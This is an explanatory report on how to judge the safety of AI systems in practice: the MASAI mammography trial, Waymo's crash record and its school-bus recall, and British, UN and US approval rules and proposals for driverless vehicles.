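MASAI also did not test an autonomous system, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The Norwegian study gives some idea of what would happen if the software cleared women by itself. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran the software on 117,709 old mammograms. Clearing everyone with a score of 7 or less would have spared radiologists from reading 68% of the mammograms but missed 32 of the 737 cancers radiologists had found. Whether that is acceptable depends on what radiologists could do with the time saved.

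MASAI has an advantage over a test of the software alone because its results include the radiologists' reactions. In the Norwegian data, radiologists had found cancer in 5.4% of mammograms with a score of 10, compared with 0.09% of the rest. Radiologists who know the score will probably read the first group more carefully and the second less carefully. Any harm from less careful reading would have added to the interval cancers in MASAI's AI group.

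Better reading of mammograms cannot find every cancer, because some are invisible on them. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to choose women for an additional MRI scan after a negative mammogram. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that among women the AI rated as high-risk, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high in those who had the scan as in those who did not. The benefit came from the MRI, and the AI's role was to decide who should get it.

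### The cost of an outcome trial

MASAI took nearly five years from the first participant in April 2021 to the main results in January 2026. Proving superiority would have required many more women. For rare events, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. With MASAI's rates, this gives:

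n = 7.85 × (0.00176 + 0.00155) ÷ (0.00176 − 0.00155)² ≈ 590,000

A trial would therefore need almost 1.2 million women to confirm a reduction as small as the one in MASAI, and probably more to measure deaths.

Trials on this scale are becoming possible. In November 2026, England launched one that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years at a cost of £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That is about £14 per woman. Running a trial within a national screening programme can keep its costs low because the women are coming for mammograms anyway.

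### Software updates and approval

Time is a harder problem than money, because developers can update the software before a trial is finished. The FDA approved new ImageChecker software in January 1999, less than seven months after the original, according to its database entry *P970058 S002*, and approved another change that September. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, but clinics could use version 2.1 from December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main results came out.

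Larsen and colleagues compared the two versions on the Norwegian mammograms. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained a top score and 24 lost one. The new version also gave top scores to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had called back by mistake. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the net benefit in practice is unknown.

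Approvers could require a five-year trial for each new way of working, such as replacing the second radiologist for low-scoring mammograms, but they could not reasonably require one for every update. For each new version, they could require a quicker check on stored mammograms. These should include mammograms from women later diagnosed with interval cancers, because testing only on cancers that radiologists found would show little about how the system handles the ones they miss. Screening programmes would also have to keep counting interval cancers after each update, because a test on stored mammograms cannot measure how radiologists will react to the new version.

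Keeping a human reader also limits the damage from a bad software update. If a new version of Transpara wrongly lowered a woman's score, one radiologist would still read her mammogram, but a second would not. A programme that let the software clear women alone would lack this protection, so it would need stronger evidence for each version.

Under American rules, the maker of even the first version of software that marks suspicious areas must show in tests that it improves radiologists' accuracy, but does not have to run an outcome trial, according to the copy of the rule in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*. Insurers could require more evidence than the FDA does. Fenton, in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, argued that Congress should end Medicare's payments for the older software, and that society should not invest heavily in new medical technology until large studies prove that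 it works in practice. If Medicare had waited for such a study before raising its payment in 2002, clinics could still have bought ImageChecker, but far fewer would have had a reason to.

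## Waymo's crash record and its school bus failures

Nobody has run a trial like MASAI for driverless cars, so the evidence on whether they make roads safer comes from cars already in service. Most of it concerns Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In the 2025–26 school year, however, they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. No collisions resulted, so these incidents do not appear in the crash statistics.

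### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash rates on a safety website, counting only the miles its cars drove with nobody in the driver's seat. It takes the crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal government and includes them regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes that its car may have helped cause without touching anything, because police records also leave out human drivers' crashes of this kind.

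The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo then adjusts it for location, because crashes are more common in dense districts, where taxis do much of their driving. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, its benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles, even if people drive most of their miles in the suburbs.

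Both rates also have to count the same thing. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the rate is one crash per 200 miles, or one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo records only its own cars' miles, so the fair comparison is with the second rate.

Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the human injury crash rate from police reports by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo cannot match its comparison by time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

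### The record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These figures imply that Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could have affected the result considerably. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. For all injury crashes, Waymo had about 183 where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and the same calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. Neither range accounts for mistakes in the benchmark.

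The benefit varies greatly by type of crash.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Another driver probably ran into the back of the Waymo in most of them, because an independent study found this pattern in earlier crashes. The car in front has less control over such a crash, although it can contribute by braking unexpectedly.

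### Evidence from insurers

The independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports on driverless cars and kept the crashes for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. This left 159 of 736 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a driver. Over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). It had 81% fewer injury crashes.

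Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance.

The study depends on the researchers' judgement about each report and on mileage that Waymo supplied. The choice of benchmark also matters a lot. In San Francisco, human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles according to Teoh and colleagues, but 6.71 according to Waymo. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from Waymo's adjustment for dense districts, since Teoh and colleagues used an average for the whole urban area. Waymo's rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and about 64% below the corrected figure. The size of the benefit in San Francisco is therefore much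 less certain than its direction.

Waymo's website gives the results of two studies of insurance claims that the company conducted with Swiss Re, a large reinsurer. Insurance claims also cover crashes that nobody reported to the police. In the first study, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. In the second, over 25 million miles, they had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared only with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, they had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so newer safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

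### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people actually drive, but they add that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". A population-outcome standard should compare a robotaxi with the driver it replaces. Many of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have hired a car with a driver, who may be safer than average. Waymo would like to compare its cars with taxis and ride-hailing services but has found no public data on their crashes and mileage.

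Waymo's cars also drive many miles empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the Waymo carried passengers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. Empty seats therefore cannot explain the fall in severe impacts.

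Robotaxis could also increase traffic. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its benefit, but this depends on which trips the taxis replace. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the human rate, so replacing one human-driven mile with five Waymo miles would still reduce injury crashes, while a trip that nobody would otherwise have driven only adds them.

### What the record can show about deaths

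In 2016, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule for failure-free trials, the cars would have to travel 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles, without a death.

Waymo has now driven nearly that far, but it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its count of three crashes with serious injuries includes any fatal ones, so at most three crashes in this record were fatal.

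A local benchmark is more suitable than the national one. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways. That rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, is higher than RAND's partly because they counted each driver in a crash separately. At this rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

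| Waymo's fatal crashes | Chance of so few at the human rate | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 15% | 2.9 |

With no fatal crashes or one, the upper bound is below 2.2, so the record would show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers in these areas. Two or three fatal crashes would be too many to show this, so even one crash that the Waymo did nothing to cause could change the conclusion. The benchmark is also rough, because slower roads are less deadly and about half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

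If Waymo's true rate is 80% below the human one, doubling the mileage would almost certainly show that it is lower. Meanwhile, Waymo cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people caused every crash in this test, so it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

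### The school bus violations

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its left side, near students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

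In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated August 20, which most of its cars received in mid-September. Waymo had earlier programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Together, the two changes could lead a car waiting for a school bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way and illegally drive on while the stop arm was still out.

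Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated the software in all the affected cars between November 5 and 17. It issued a formal recall of those 3,067 vehicles in December. The recall report lists 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and states that no collisions occurred. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

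Some incidents were more dangerous than the lack of collisions suggests. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the Austin school district described a car passing a stopped bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, "while the student was still in the road". The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. Waymo declined, according to safety engineer Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

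### Violations after the update

The violations continued in January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, described one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker who helps cars in confusing situations. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. Two days later, another Waymo passed a bus on a route for children with special needs.

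In the January 12 incident, the car stopped correctly, and a remote assistant then gave it the wrong answer. That mistake was not the fault in the recall, so the incident does not prove that the software update failed. An approver testing how Waymo's cars handle school buses would have to test the software and also measure how often remote assistants are wrong. The NTSB's account was preliminary, and in March 2026 the board had not yet determined a cause.

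Koopman also doubts that Waymo's explanation in the recall report covers all the earlier violations. The explanation is that cars stopped or were stopping and then moved off too soon, but Koopman says many of the videos show cars that never visibly slowed down.

### One fault in every car

Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because they all ran the affected software. A human driver who misunderstands a traffic rule affects one car, but a faulty software release may cause every Waymo car that meets the same situation to make the same mistake. An Austin school police official whom Koopman quotes said that about 98% of the drivers cited for passing a school bus in one semester were not cited again. Waymo's cars passed buses repeatedly because the same software, in effect a single driver, controlled all of them.

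When cars share software, one correction can reach the whole fleet within days, but if engineers misjudge the cause of a problem, every car receives the inadequate correction. Waymo had a similar problem with flooded roads. After an empty car encountered an impassable flooded section of road on April 20, 2026, Waymo issued a recall that covered both generations of its driving system, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

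The crash rate did not reveal the school bus fault because it includes only crashes. If one of the cars had seriously injured a child, Waymo would have had four serious crashes instead of three, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen only from 95% to 93%.

Frequent updates make the average even less informative about current software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes this objection in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, and that researchers usually group different versions of a safety technology together. About 63% of its miles do date from after July 2025, when its total passed 100 million. But the faulty release was in wide use for only about eight weeks, or roughly 16 million miles. At Waymo's usual rate, its cars would average about 0.2 serious-injury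 crashes over that distance, and even if a release tripled the rate, the most likely number would still be zero.

### Whether Waymo does better than people near school buses

After one of the later violations, Waymo told an Austin television station that it had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. It also said it was "invested in demonstrating exceptional driving performance around school bus interactions" that would surpass human-driven vehicles. Koopman points out that Waymo did not claim its cars already do better than human drivers around school buses. The pedestrian figure also averages over all driving, so it does not measure how often the cars stop for school buses.

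The available counts do not favour Waymo. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses, 24 of them to Waymo. Koopman divides the 24 by Waymo's roughly 200 cars in the city to get a rate of 12%, and estimates about 1% for human drivers. But based on NHTSA's figures, a Waymo drives roughly 650 to 1,000 miles a week, while a private car that covers 12,000 miles a year drives about 230 miles a week. Adjusting for mileage reduces Waymo's rate from 12 times the human rate to between three and four times. This is a rough estimate, because it ignores differences in where and when the cars drive.

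A proper comparison would use the number of times each kind of car met a stopped school bus:

violation rate = illegal passings ÷ encounters with a stopped bus

Waymo could use its driving records to count its encounters with stopped school buses. Researchers could count human drivers' encounters using the cameras on Austin's school buses, if they also counted the cars that stop. They would need to compare Waymo with human drivers on the same routes and at the same hours, and report each Waymo software release separately. Waymo's safety board looked at information on how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not give the rates.

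This per-decision test needs far less driving than a comparison of injuries. If people illegally pass one bus in 100, about 300 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that a new release does better than people. To detect the August fault before it reached the public, the tests would have to include buses that stay stopped long enough for the car to start moving again.

### California's freeway ban

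In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles used similar evidence to bar Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because of the repeated construction-zone incidents, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions.

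Sataua reports that Waymo had already paused its freeway rides nationwide after similar incidents in May, then made changes and brought the rides back gradually from late July. After the November ban, it paused them nationwide again but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. California will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

The comparison behind Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes excludes freeways, so it does not address the department's concern. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to report a separate result for them. The department also took no action against the city service, for which the evidence of benefit is much better.

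### Koopman's objection to averages

Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that an overall reduction in harm is necessary but not sufficient. He imagines that driverless cars replace all human drivers and annual US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. Koopman expects the public would reject this outcome despite the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks the public would be right.

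He calls such a pattern a risk hot spot, meaning a group of incidents that share a feature, such as the same victims, the same broken rule or the same design fault. He would therefore require a driverless car to meet several conditions. It should cause no more total harm than human drivers, avoid shifting risk onto groups such as pedestrians, obey traffic laws unless there is a good reason not to, and have no known defect that would justify a recall. A good result on one condition could not make up for failing another. In each situation, the car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a standard that British law also uses.

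The thought experiment shows convincingly that people care about who is harmed and how. It is a weaker argument against using the cars, because banning them would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year. Koopman's conditions avoid those deaths only if an operator can correct the hot spot or keep the cars away from it, which is often possible in practice. In Austin, he wanted Waymo to avoid stopped school buses or put safety drivers in the cars near them until it had fixed the fault, and did not ask it to shut down.

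Such restrictions can also cause harm. Suppose a pause during school bus hours had moved 40,000 miles a week from Waymo's cars in Austin to human drivers. At the rates Waymo reports for the city, this would have caused about one extra injury crash every nine weeks and one extra serious-injury crash every three years. An approver would have to weigh these crashes against the chance that a Waymo would hit a child, which nobody has estimated. Safety drivers might have avoided most of both risks, at a financial cost to the company.

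A population-outcome standard can therefore support a restriction if the approver compares the unrestricted service with the same service kept away from school buses. Waymo's record is a good argument against replacing all its taxis with human drivers, but it does not show that the unrestricted service was better than the restricted one.

Waymo's researchers largely accept that an average is not enough. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) say that choosing between total harm and behaviour in single events is a "false choice", and that an approver needs to consider both. They list 12 criteria Waymo uses before releasing new software. One compares predicted crash rates with a human benchmark, and another measures compliance with traffic laws, including the success rate per encounter for the most important rules. This is the best reply to Koopman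 because it adopts much of his position while keeping the evidence on total harm.

Favarò and colleagues describe Waymo's release criteria but leave out the numerical targets, so people outside Waymo cannot tell how the August release passed. The targets may have been too lenient, or the tests may not have included the situation in which the cars went wrong.

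## British law and the UN regulation on driverless vehicles

In Britain, the transport secretary will decide whether a driverless vehicle is safe enough for public roads, and will have to take account of published safety principles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives those principles two aims, one about how well each vehicle drives and one about the safety of the roads as a whole.

### The two aims of the Act

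The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation document that includes a draft of the principles, sets out the aims:

- Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
- Road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would be without them.

The safer-roads aim is a population-outcome standard. The careful-driver aim is closer to a per-decision standard, because the government plans to assess it by examining how a vehicle behaves in particular situations.

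The aims also use different human benchmarks. Careful and competent drivers are sober and attentive, but some people now driving on British roads are not. A car slightly better than the average motorist could therefore make the roads safer without meeting the careful-driver aim. Travel could also become more dangerous even if a car met that aim, for example if it attracted passengers from trains.

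Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed three possible benchmarks: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. All respondents agreed that driverless vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer, so the commissions left the choice to ministers. When the government later proposed the competent and careful driver, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

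### How the approval test works

A vehicle first needs type approval, which requires an authority to check that it meets technical standards. It then needs authorisation, which requires that it can drive itself safely and legally. The draft principles of June 17, 2026, which are guidance for authorisation, set the required level of safety at that of a careful and competent driver, although the Act would allow a higher one.

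Most of the ten principles resemble what a driving examiner expects of a human driver. A vehicle should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. It should interact safely with vulnerable road users and the emergency services, and operate only within the limits of its design.

Testers can check these behaviours in simulations, on tracks and in road trials. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for driverless vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems, which defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

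The other two principles are harder to apply. Vehicles should improve road safety "for all", without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. No test of a single vehicle can show this in advance. Any comparison with human drivers should also use data from similar places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This fits the careful-driver aim better than Waymo's benchmark does, but ordinary crash and mileage statistics do not separate careful drivers from others.

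The draft sets no maximum error rate for a vehicle, so approval will depend on expert judgement. After approval, the transport secretary must monitor the vehicles and publish a report each year on whether they meet both aims.

### Why there is no numerical target

Some people suggested a target such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport gives several reasons for refusing:

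- Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
- Crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable.
- Collision figures arrive too late for the transport secretary to use them at authorisation.

By a rough calculation, London's test fleet would need about 11 years without a serious-injury crash to show that it does better than human drivers. *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) reports that a couple of dozen driverless vehicles were on test there in October 2026, all with safety drivers. If 24 cars each drove 1,000 miles a week, they would cover about 1.25 million miles a year. Human drivers in Waymo's American cities have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so by the 3/n rule the London cars would need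 about 14 million miles without one to show a lower rate.

Crashes with any injury are much more common, at 3.77 per million miles, so about eight months without one would be enough. But that result would come from cars with a safety driver ready to take over, and the government has to decide whether to allow cars without a safety driver.

These are good reasons for not using a collision target at authorisation, but weaker reasons for not setting one for the annual reports. By then the vehicles will have driven further, and figures that arrive late can still be used. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence proposed checking design and testing before approval and comparing the vehicles with human drivers later. Without a target set in advance, a minister could describe almost any result as satisfactory. The government already has a target for the roads as a whole, a 65% cut in deaths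 and serious injuries by 2035.

The government could also set numerical limits on behaviour, such as how often a vehicle may fail to give way at a pedestrian crossing. Testers could measure these rates before approval, because a vehicle may encounter hundreds of crossings in a few weeks.

### Whether careful vehicles make roads safer

The Department for Transport reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. This reasoning is plausible but depends on several assumptions.

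Careful drivers almost certainly crash less than average drivers. The department notes that human error contributed to 88% of collisions recorded in 2020. But driverless cars would not necessarily reduce collisions by 88%, since even careful people make errors and software can make new ones.

Good behaviour in a test is a less certain sign of good behaviour in use for software than for people. An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive because people who drive well for that long usually have other abilities the test doesn't check, such as recognising an unusual vehicle. Software may lack those abilities, and an update can change its behaviour after the test, as happened when Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses.

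Even if every mile is safer, extra driving can cancel the benefit. Let k be a driverless car's crash rate divided by the rate of the drivers it replaces, and let m be the number of miles it drives for each human-driven mile it replaces. Total crashes fall only if:

k × m < 1

Waymo's crash rate is low enough that its cars could add a lot of extra driving without increasing total crashes. But if a car crashes only 30% less often, k is 0.7, and total crashes would rise if empty trips and new journeys added more than 43% to the miles it replaces. If a car were only as safe as the drivers it replaced, any extra driving would increase crashes. A test of a vehicle's behaviour cannot measure m.

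Other drivers may react badly too. One respondent to the call for evidence warned that overly cautious vehicles could provoke aggressive driving. Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic of driverless cars, describes overtaking a test vehicle in London that had stopped in a one-way street because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way.

The department relies mainly on Waymo's crash record, and acknowledges that it comes from one operator outside Britain. The record shows that driverless cars can reduce injuries. But Waymo's cars did not have to pass the British test, so their record does not show that the test would keep out worse cars. Only the annual monitoring can show that, and it will need to count miles, the journeys that people would otherwise have made, and collisions between other vehicles.

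### Responses to the draft

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the 80 responses to the call for evidence. Of the 53 people and organisations that answered a question about using the principles before deployment, 45% agreed with the government's approach and 23% disagreed. Some critics objected that the approach relies too much on evidence from manufacturers, and compared it unfavourably with the licensing of human drivers and the regulation of medicines. Others thought a human benchmark was unambitious, because the public expects much more of railways and airlines.

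The consultation on the draft closed on September 9, 2026. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport industry body ITS UK, supports the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation". The government does not appear to have published the outcome by early December. It plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

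### UN Regulation No. 185

British type approval will also draw on new international rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A matching global technical regulation, No. 26, also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

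Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In its formal notice of July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

Like the British Act, the regulation requires safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, but it does not express this as a number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an American law firm's analysis of the draft global version, notes that the performance requirements are general statements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative told the forum that the rules do not rely mainly on pass-or-fail tests, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

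- A safety management system is the set of procedures by which a company finds and controls risks, from design until the vehicle leaves service. Auditors check it periodically.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed for.
- In-service monitoring requires the company to watch its vehicles' performance and report problems to the authorities.

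A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones. For example, a company might claim that its car poses no unreasonable risk to people on pedestrian crossings at night. It could argue that the car detects people early enough to stop, and slows down whenever detection is uncertain. It might support the detection claim with an error rate from stored images, and the braking claim with results from a test track. Reviewers can challenge any part, for instance by asking whether the images include people in dark clothing.

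A safety case can combine both standards, since a company can use error rates before approval and add crash rates later. It also suits vehicles with very different designs and routes. Its main weakness is that two reviewers can read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable. The certificate that Levy and Perl propose is easy to check but covers only a small part of what makes a vehicle safe.

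Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports the structure but argues that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent checks them. It wants companies to report miles driven as well as crashes.

Much will depend on how national authorities apply the rules. GRVA (2026), the UN working party that drafted them, sent guidance to the forum in November on what evidence companies should provide. The working party is still discussing who counts as a road user. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

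### US federal and Californian rules

The United States supported the UN rules, but their adoption does not change American law, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy them into its own regulations. Manufacturers there certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and as of March 2026 no federal standard covered automated driving itself. A company whose vehicle meets the existing standards therefore does not have to prove to the federal government that its software drives safely.

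NHTSA mainly acts after vehicles are on the road, as it did with Waymo's school bus fault. In 2026, it asked to extend its crash-reporting requirement for three years in a lighter form. The agency is also reviewing older vehicle standards that may no longer serve a safety purpose, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

California does require approval in advance. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to operate driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The department can also restrict a service it has already approved, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

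### A proposal for vehicles ten times safer than people

Some campaigners think that matching a careful driver is far too low a standard. Families for Safe Streets (2026), an American organisation founded by people who lost relatives in road crashes or whose relatives were seriously injured, released its own proposal on June 24. Under the "Gain and Guard Rule" in Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always*, a company must meet two conditions before full commercial deployment:

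- Gain: its vehicles have at least 90% fewer deaths, injuries and crashes than human drivers, averaged over all the conditions in which they may operate.
- Guard: its vehicles are never worse than human drivers in any single operating environment, such as a particular district or type of weather.

The Guard condition prevents a company from using excellent results on easy roads to hide dangerous driving elsewhere. It addresses the objection to averages raised by Koopman, who contributed to the proposal.

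Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a newsletter review by another contributor, argues that the Gain condition is realistic because Waymo already meets it. Waymo meets it only for serious injuries. Its 82% reduction in all injury crashes makes its cars between five and six times safer than human drivers. To be ten times safer, which requires a 90% reduction, Waymo could have had at most 102 injury crashes instead of 183. But 88 of the 183 were front-to-rear crashes, and in most of those another driver probably hit the Waymo. If that number stayed the same, Waymo would have to cut its other injury crashes from 95 to 14. The condition may therefore be nearly impossible to meet while human drivers share the road, unless regulators count only crashes that the driverless car helped cause.

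The Guard condition is even harder to check. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death in each environment to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers there, and Waymo has driven less than that in total. Safer cars and smaller environments both make deaths rarer, so a company needs longer to show that its cars meet the condition.

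Chance can also make a safe system look dangerous. Suppose a company operates in 100 environments, and human drivers would have one injury crash in each during the test period. The company's cars are ten times safer everywhere, so they average 0.1 crashes in each. The chance of two or more crashes in any one environment is about 0.5%, but the chance of this in at least one of the 100 is 37%. A regulator who took the rule literally would then reject a system that is safer than human drivers everywhere. However, a regulator who dismissed every such cluster as bad luck would miss real faults.

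Changing Lanes suggests that regulators agree in advance on a common list of environments and on how much driving each one needs before its results count. It also suggests that they judge performance in each environment by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and unlawful behaviour instead of deaths. At the injury rate in Waymo's human benchmark, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough for one environment, whereas a standard based on deaths would need 300 million miles.

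The proposal already covers persistent violations of the law, such as passing stopped school buses or blocking crossings. These would lead to a review, then suspension and finally loss of the right to operate, even if nobody was hurt. Regulators can count violations quickly, but as with the school buses in Austin, they need human violation rates from the same places to make a fair comparison with people. Some violations also matter much more than others.

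The proposal also requires vehicles to detect people equally well regardless of skin tone, age, body type or use of a mobility device such as a wheelchair. Unlike crash statistics, this per-decision test can protect small groups before deployment.

### The cost of waiting for safer vehicles

A strict standard may lead to more deaths if it delays vehicles that already drive more safely than people. The research institute RAND modelled this problem in 2017. Changing Lanes reports that, in RAND's model, releasing vehicles when they are only somewhat safer than human drivers saves more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

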